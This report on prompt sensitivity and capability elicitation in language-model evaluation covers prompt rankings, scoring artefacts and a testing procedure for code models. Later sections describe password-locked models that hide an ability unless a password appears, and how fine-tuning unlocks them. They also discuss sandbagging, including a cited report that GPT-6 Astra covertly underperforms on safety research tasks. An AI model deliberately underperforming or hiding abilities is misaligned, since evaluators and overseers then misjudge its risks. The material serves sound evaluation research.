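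A model's best score across prompts can be far above its mean. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B both reached 74% with their best prompts, the highest of 16 models, but averaged 17% and 15%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore also propose a combined score, best × (1 − (best − mean)), which is about 0.32 for Falcon. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, adopted the best, mean and combined scores.

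Testing every prompt on every question is expensive. Polo and colleagues reduce the cost by asking only a small sample of the combinations and filling in the rest with a model from educational testing:

P(prompt i gets question j right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the quality of the prompt and βⱼ is the difficulty of the question. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, this method recovered the spread of scores over 100 prompts with the computation needed to run two to four prompts in full.

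None of these summaries would have helped in Feng's experiment, because the best, mean and worst accuracy of the five hand-written prompts are all consistent with a model that gives nearly every function the same answer. A test with two classes should summarise either discrimination or recall and the false positive rate separately. The formula also needs to change. A prompt that makes a model flag more code raises accuracy on vulnerable functions and lowers it on safe ones, so no single θ can describe that prompt. Replacing "gets right" with "flags" and fitting the two classes separately ought to solve this, although Polo and colleagues didn't test that version.

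### Prompt rankings that change with the sample

A search for the best prompt assumes that the same prompt will consistently rank first. Du, Liang and colleagues tested this in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (June 2026), using 20 prompts, three models of up to about 7 billion parameters and two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU. They ranked the prompts on each of five random samples of questions.

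With 200 questions per sample, Mistral had a different best prompt on MMLU in each of the five samples. Phi's rankings on GSM8K agreed much better, with an average correlation of 0.91, but three different prompts still came first. The bad prompts stayed at the bottom, while the good ones were nearly tied and kept changing places. Choosing among nearly tied prompts affects accuracy very little, so these changes in ranking matter mainly for claims that one prompt is better than another.

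Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest value of mean − σ/√K, where σ is the standard deviation of its scores over K samples. This penalises prompts with erratic results. On held-out samples, the rule beat choosing by the mean in six of 18 settings, tied in eight and lost in four, so the evidence for it is weak.

Some of the variation appears even when the prompt is unchanged. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models in May 2026 whether they agreed with statements expressing stereotypes. The answer changed in 10.5% of cases on average across three rewordings of the question, and in 6.3% across three identical calls, even though the researchers had set the models to minimise randomness. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7.5. So more than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording would have appeared without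 any rewording, and researchers can't separate the two effects unless they also repeat identical prompts.

The same study supports spreading a test over many prompts. It estimated each model's average score over 360 prompts, which differed in task, role and tone as well as wording. An audit of 200 calls with a single prompt was off by 10.6 points on average, while one that spread 200 calls at random over prompts and statements was off by 1.9. A tester who only wants the average over many prompts therefore needs no more calls than a single-prompt test uses.

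### Whether the scoring creates the sensitivity

Hua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, object that much of this sensitivity comes from how testers score the answers. They gave seven models 12 prompts on each of six benchmarks and scored the replies in two ways. For the conventional score, they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers or matched the reply against a fixed pattern. For the other, they gave a second language model the question, the correct answer and the reply, and had it judge whether the two answers meant the same thing.

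On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation across prompts of 28 points with conventional scoring and half a point with the judge. For the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings from different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. A judge isn't always necessary, since the two methods were almost equally stable on MATH, where the conventional script recognises equivalent formulas.

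Some of the older results look like this kind of artefact. Mizrahi and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 scored 4% when asked which of two words was longer, and 70% when the words were in quotation marks. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 4% can hardly measure how well the model compares lengths. More likely, the scoring script rejected most of the replies.

The objection has limits. When people checked the replies that Hua and colleagues had collected, they found that the choice among the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those in GPQA. Stable averages can hide many individual changes, as they did in the programming tests. Rigid scoring also cannot explain the results of Shahriar and colleagues, whose models had to answer YES or NO and still flagged far more code when given one alarming sentence.

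The objection only partly applies to frozen CodeBERT. The model's predictions come from the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise, but it generates no text that a judge could interpret more generously, so the remedy has to be calibration or AUROC.

A judge also needs its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that replacing a script with a judge leaves open how sensitive the judge itself is to prompt wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same reply under two equivalent prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven, though ten questions is a very small sample. In a much larger study, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the judge's prompt sometimes reversed the ranking of the models under test, and combining several judge prompts made the verdicts considerably more stable. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the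 correct answer, which made its task easier, and changing the judge from Gemini to GPT-4o-mini hardly affected their results.

### A procedure for testing a code model

Official guidance now covers part of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft for public comment in January 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of governments that work on AI testing, builds on that draft. It advises testers to score all models in the same way, but to use identical prompts when testing whether a wording works better for one model than another, and to adapt the prompt to the model when finding out what it is capable of. It also recommends recording every prompt change, with its reason and effect.

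Neither document is about code. The following procedure applies the evidence above to the Devign functions, with 2,732 each for validation and testing.

To test a chat model, we can write five requests and an inverted version of each, then use all ten with and without step-by-step reasoning. These 20 prompts keep the effect of reasoning separate from that of wording. Each prompt ends with the same demand for a last line that reads VULNERABLE or SAFE. For a model like CodeBERT, we can combine four templates with five sets of label words, after checking that the tokenizer doesn't split any of the words.

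Demonstrations should come only from the training functions, and prompts should be chosen using only the validation functions. The first round scores 20 prompts on 250 validation functions of each class, and the second scores the best five on the remaining validation functions. If the leading prompts differ by less than about two standard errors, they count as tied and the shortest is used. The choice should be fixed before anything is run on the test functions.

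Prompts should be chosen by AUROC if the model supplies probabilities and by discrimination if it doesn't. The standard error of discrimination is up to 1.9 points with all the validation functions and up to 4.5 with the 500 used in the first round, so that round can only weed out clearly bad prompts. A reply without a verdict should count as not flagged, as Hinrichs and colleagues suggest, and the number of such replies should be reported.

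The controls should include flagging every function, flagging none, and flagging only those above a certain length, with the threshold set on the training functions. Showing that a search algorithm is worth its complexity requires comparing its result with the best of an equal number of random prompts.

The calls for one chat model add up as follows:

| Step | Model calls |
|---|---|
| 20 prompts on 500 validation functions | 10,000 |
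| Best five on the other 2,232 | 11,160 |
| Chosen prompt on all test functions | 2,732 |
| Two of the 20 prompts, drawn at random, on each test function | 5,464 |
| Chosen prompt twice more on 500 test functions | 1,000 |
| Total | 30,356 |

This takes about eleven times as many calls as testing one prompt. The fourth step gives the average score over all 20 prompts and shows how often each one flags code, to within about three points (one standard error). That is too coarse to identify the worst prompt reliably, because the lowest of 20 noisy scores is usually low partly by chance. Running all 20 prompts on both splits would identify it, and would take 109,280 calls. For CodeBERT there is no reason not to do this, because each call is one pass through a small network. Scoring GenAP's 420 or so prompts on a full split would take more than a million calls.

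The number of tokens used depends on the length of each prompt as well as the number of calls. In the study by Aali and colleagues, the step-by-step prompt added 164 tokens to each question and BFRS added 1,741, because every call includes its demonstrations. Over 2,732 functions, that comes to 0.4 million and 4.8 million extra tokens. Demonstrations that contain whole C functions could be even longer, and they don't fit within CodeBERT's 512-token limit.

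The published results should include:

- every prompt in full, including the rejected ones, and how many the tester tried
- which functions served for demonstrations, for choosing and for the final score
- the rule for turning a reply into a verdict, and the number of replies without one
- the four counts of the confusion matrix for each prompt, with standard errors
- the score of the chosen prompt and the average over all 20, with and without reasoning
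- how many verdicts changed when the same prompt ran again

A tester limited to 2,732 calls can give each test function one of the 20 prompts at random. This takes no more calls than an ordinary single-prompt test, and the resulting estimates of average recall and false positive rate don't depend on one person's choice of words.

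## Judging a model's abilities from a prompt that fails

When a model fails a task, such as exploiting a software flaw, with one prompt, an evaluator can't conclude that the model is unable to do it, because another prompt might succeed. This matters because a company may release the model based on that conclusion. A mediocre prompt is less of a problem when comparing two models, provided it handicaps both about equally.

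### Lower and upper bounds

Let S be all the ways of running the model that its users could plausibly find, including prompts, tools and settings. Let score(s) be the share of test tasks that the model solves when run in way s. For a decision about risk, the ability that matters is the highest of these scores:

ability = max score(s), over all s in S

The evaluator tries only a part of S, called T. The best result in T can't exceed the best result in S, so

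max score(s) over T ≤ ability

Every success therefore sets a lower bound on the model's ability, however clumsy the prompt. Failures don't set an upper bound, because even after a thousand prompts score zero, the next one might score 100%. To get an upper bound, the evaluator has to assume a limit on how much more effort could improve the score, for instance that nobody will beat the best score in T by more than ten points.

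OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on the security test ExploitBench and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The model can therefore do at least 42.4% of the ExploitGym tasks, and it may be able to do some of those it failed.

Even a success shows that a model has an ability only if the result is better than a guess or a constant answer and the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) illustrate the second condition with the task of translating single words from French to English. It is reasonable to tell the model to act as a professional translator, but not to paste a French-English dictionary into the prompt. They say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it does the task well as prompted, and *possesses* it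 if some reasonable prompt would make it do so.

If an evaluator draws 20 prompts at random from those that users would write, and all 20 fail on a task, up to 14% of users' prompts might still work, at 95% confidence, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Showing that fewer than one prompt in 1,000 works would take about 3,000 random prompts, all failing. Even if only one prompt in 1,000 works, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 users succeeds when each tries once.

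This calculation also overstates how much an evaluator can conclude from a sample of prompts, because it assumes that users draw prompts at random. Users learn from their failures, copy what worked for others and add tools, and the sample reflects none of this.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so nobody can tell how much of it a test missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with a known ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal. These *password-locked* models do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise.

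For programming, they used 3,837 problems that GPT-4 could solve and made the locked model as follows:

1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPT-4's solutions. This was the strong programmer.
2. They trained Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong one. It did so badly, but it made real attempts.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the DeepSeek model to give the strong model's answers when the password was present and Pythia's answers when it was absent.

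The researchers treated the model's score with the password as its known ability, then tried to recover that ability without the password by training the model further on problems they had set aside for this purpose.

Training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, including programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole program. When the researchers locked several subjects with different passwords, training on demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too.

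So few examples can hardly teach a model to program, so training on them counts as revealing an ability rather than adding one. For searched prompts such as GenAP's, it remained unclear which of the two had happened. The lock was also easy to weaken. On two of the four main tasks, even training on the *weak* model's answers slightly improved the locked model.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, the locked model performed better than Llama-7B but below its own hidden level, no matter how many answers they added. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a test of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Demonstrations may not bring out a model's hidden ability if it exceeds that of anyone who can demonstrate the task.

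An evaluator without good demonstrations can still train a model by rewarding correct answers. In one test, the researchers had the locked model write 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64 and repeated the cycle 50 times, for a total of 32,000 solutions. This recovered most of the programming ability. It worked less well in mathematics, where the model imitating Pythia rarely solved a problem, so there was little to reward. When the locked model produced random tokens instead of weak attempts, the training did not improve it.

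This matters especially for exploits. An evaluator can check automatically whether an exploit works, so rewards are easy to assign, but training on those rewards requires a model that sometimes succeeds.

The experiment compares fine-tuning with an ordinary prompt, which by design reveals none of the locked model's ability above the weak model's level. It doesn't show how much a determined search for prompts would have revealed. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models are poorly suited to testing such searches, because they made no effort to protect the lock against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training).

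### What fine-tuning says about CodeBERT

If a model has an ability that the prompt fails to elicit, a little training should bring it out. Wang and colleagues' results with small training sets allow a rough check. Training on 256 functions raised their prompted CodeBERT's score on Devign by only about two points, while the full training set raised it by about ten. In a locked multiple-choice model, training on that many examples would have recovered most of the hidden ability.

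That looks like a model learning the task rather than using an ability it already had. It is better evidence against a hidden ability to find vulnerabilities than any number of failed prompts, but it too depends on assuming that an ability left over from pretraining is about as easy to unlock as one that researchers have just trained into a model. Greenblatt and colleagues doubt this, because they had trained their models specifically for the hidden task, which may have made the strong behaviour unusually easy to unlock. In a small experiment with 18-million-parameter models, those locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

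(Devign's many wrong labels would also hide part of any such talent.)

### A hidden ability and a badly prompted one

A locked model and a badly prompted one may get the same low score, but bad prompts tend to leave traces. When GPT-5 mini did badly at circuit design, its failed replies contained extra testbenches, and other wordings of the prompt gave much better scores. Variation like this is a sign that the model can do more than its score on the worst prompt suggests.

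A deliberate lock can remove these signs. The locked model writes programs like those of a weak model, so its failures appear to come from a lack of ability. Twenty rewordings of the prompt may all score the same, and an evaluator could mistake that consistent score for the model's true limit. They would also have almost no chance of guessing the password. If it consisted of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 3 × 10²³ possibilities.

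Fine-tuning helps with both problems because it doesn't depend on finding the right words. But it requires access to the model's weights or a training service, which outside evaluators often lack.

A model might also hold back without anyone having trained it to, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses evidence of this in a current model. A clearer prompt won't help if the model understands the task and does it badly anyway. The password experiments are only a partial guide to sandbagging, because a password is a simple switch and a model's reasons for underperforming could depend on the situation in much more complicated ways.

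### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Many of the mistakes an evaluator can make lie outside the prompt. The nonprofit ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, to test how well a model explores, works out the rules and plans. The score reflects how many actions the model needs compared with people.

A model playing such a game needs software, often called a *harness*, that sends it each new screen, carries out its chosen move and controls what it can see of its own history. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other uses features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

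ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Developer's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The lowest score in the right-hand column is 34 points above the highest in the middle one. Reasoning effort seems to matter enormously in the standard set-up and hardly at all in the other, though ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. The better result also cost less at maximum effort, about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

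GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor released in November, scored 100% with the adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI had found the cause in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Rewording the instructions could not have restored that reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth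 as much output.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardised method without developer-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both sides have a point. The standard set-up shows how models compare when each has to manage its own notes. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score there was nearly useless as evidence of what the model can't do, since two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products tripled the result.

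ARC Prize now runs both the standard and the adapted set-up, and says in its testing policy that it labels them separately. Readers still have to look for the label. The table on ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 with the standard set-up in the same column as 99.95% for GPT-6 with the adapted set-up, less than two months later. With the standard set-up for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

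### How much effort is enough

No standard can list every prompt, so standards writers have focused on how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to succeed. Guidelines from the evaluation nonprofit METR (2024) sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. Under them, the evaluator first gives the model basic instruction-following training, suitable tools and room to reason, then works through its failures on practice tasks before running the real test.

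| Kind of failure | Example | What to do on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to ability, with an easy fix that works for all tasks | The software cuts off the instructions | Repair it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on practice tasks |
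| Trade-off: a fix for this task may do harm on others | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Repair it as if spurious, or fix it on practice tasks and leave what remains |

GPT-5 mini's testbenches would count as spurious failures, as would a refusal to answer. An evaluator who calls a failure real is judging that more effort probably wouldn't help.

The treatment of spurious failures can change a model's score. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 15 because of a formatting fault and fails 45 because it can't solve them. Its raw score is 40%. Counting the 15 as successes raises the score to 55%. If the evaluator instead fixes the fault and the model solves those 15 tasks at the same rate as the rest (40 of 85), the score is about 47%. METR permits both adjustments, and counting the failures as successes is safer if the aim is to avoid underestimating the model.

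METR also lists warning signs. A model that fails even the easy tasks has probably been set up badly, since success should fall as tasks get harder. A practice score far above the test score suggests that the evaluator has tailored the prompts to the practice tasks. Evaluators should check their procedure on a well-known model, and METR suggests also trying it on a password-locked one.

In the final report, the evaluators must declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover future improvements. The inequality depends on both declarations being true. METR recommends testing them afterwards by having another team try to beat the score. If that team fails, the result is more convincing than the first team's word, though it is still not proof. In 2024, METR called its guidelines informed guesses that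 it had not yet tried out in a full evaluation.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a checklist for the same work. Researchers must set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data separate, and try every prompting technique that could help. They must also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved models as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have, so an evaluator who skips them can greatly underestimate a model's abilities.

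In the European Union, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign it commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. Its examples of techniques include fine-tuning, tools, more computation per answer and prompt engineering. At a minimum, the elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could do and the tools and software that developers expect people to use with the model.

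The code also says that evaluation teams should get enough time and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. It suggests at least 20 working days in most cases. Teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The code mentions rerunning tests with prompts of different strength as one way to show that a result is sound.

The Code of Practice sets no number of prompts and no stopping rule. Its "state of the art" standard changes as the field advances, which makes sense when two settings can triple a score, but it also leaves much to the developer's judgement. Signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

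Developers describe their own tests in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' disclosures with the code's requirements. The practices it found included flexible output-length limits in hacking tests and pass@5 scores, which allow five attempts, in tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

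### Whether heavy elicitation overstates ability

Most people won't match a score that took experts a month of prompt writing, custom tools and repeated attempts. If companies and regulators treat that score as the model's ordinary performance, they may hold back a useful model or restrict it unnecessarily. METR (2024) made avoiding excessive caution an aim of its example evaluation protocol.

Some heavy elicitation overstates ability, even for experts. When a prompt is chosen for its high score, that score is partly due to luck and needs to be confirmed on fresh tasks. A model may also have memorised published solutions, so METR advises keeping them out of the training data. Tools make ability harder still to judge. In one ARC Prize set-up, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance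 of the model and its tools.

Repeated attempts help only someone who can tell which one succeeded. An attacker can run five exploits and keep the one that works, so pass@5 is a realistic measure of that danger. A developer who asks five times whether a function is safe and gets three "yes" and two "no" answers has no similar way to check which are right. Claims about vulnerability detection as a product should therefore use the score for a single answer.

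The average user's results are also the wrong measure of misuse risk, because only one person has to find a working prompt and others can copy it. If the model's weights are public or stolen, people can also fine-tune it. But a high score doesn't show how much harm the model would add, because the people who could get that score from it might manage the task without it. Finding that out takes experiments in which people attempt the task with and without the model.

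Ordinary users can also get better results than a test shows. The settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score were already switched on in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding agent, so the plain, standardised test gave too low an estimate of what users would get.

Evaluators should publish two scores. The first should measure the product as people normally use it, averaged over many prompt wordings. The second should measure the best result a plausible misuser could get, reported with the time and computation required. UK AISI also distinguishes misusers by technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power.

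The gap between the two scores may close with time. UK AISI thinks elicitation experiments could help forecast what later models will do. For example, older models had to be told to reason step by step, but o3 Mini does so without being told.
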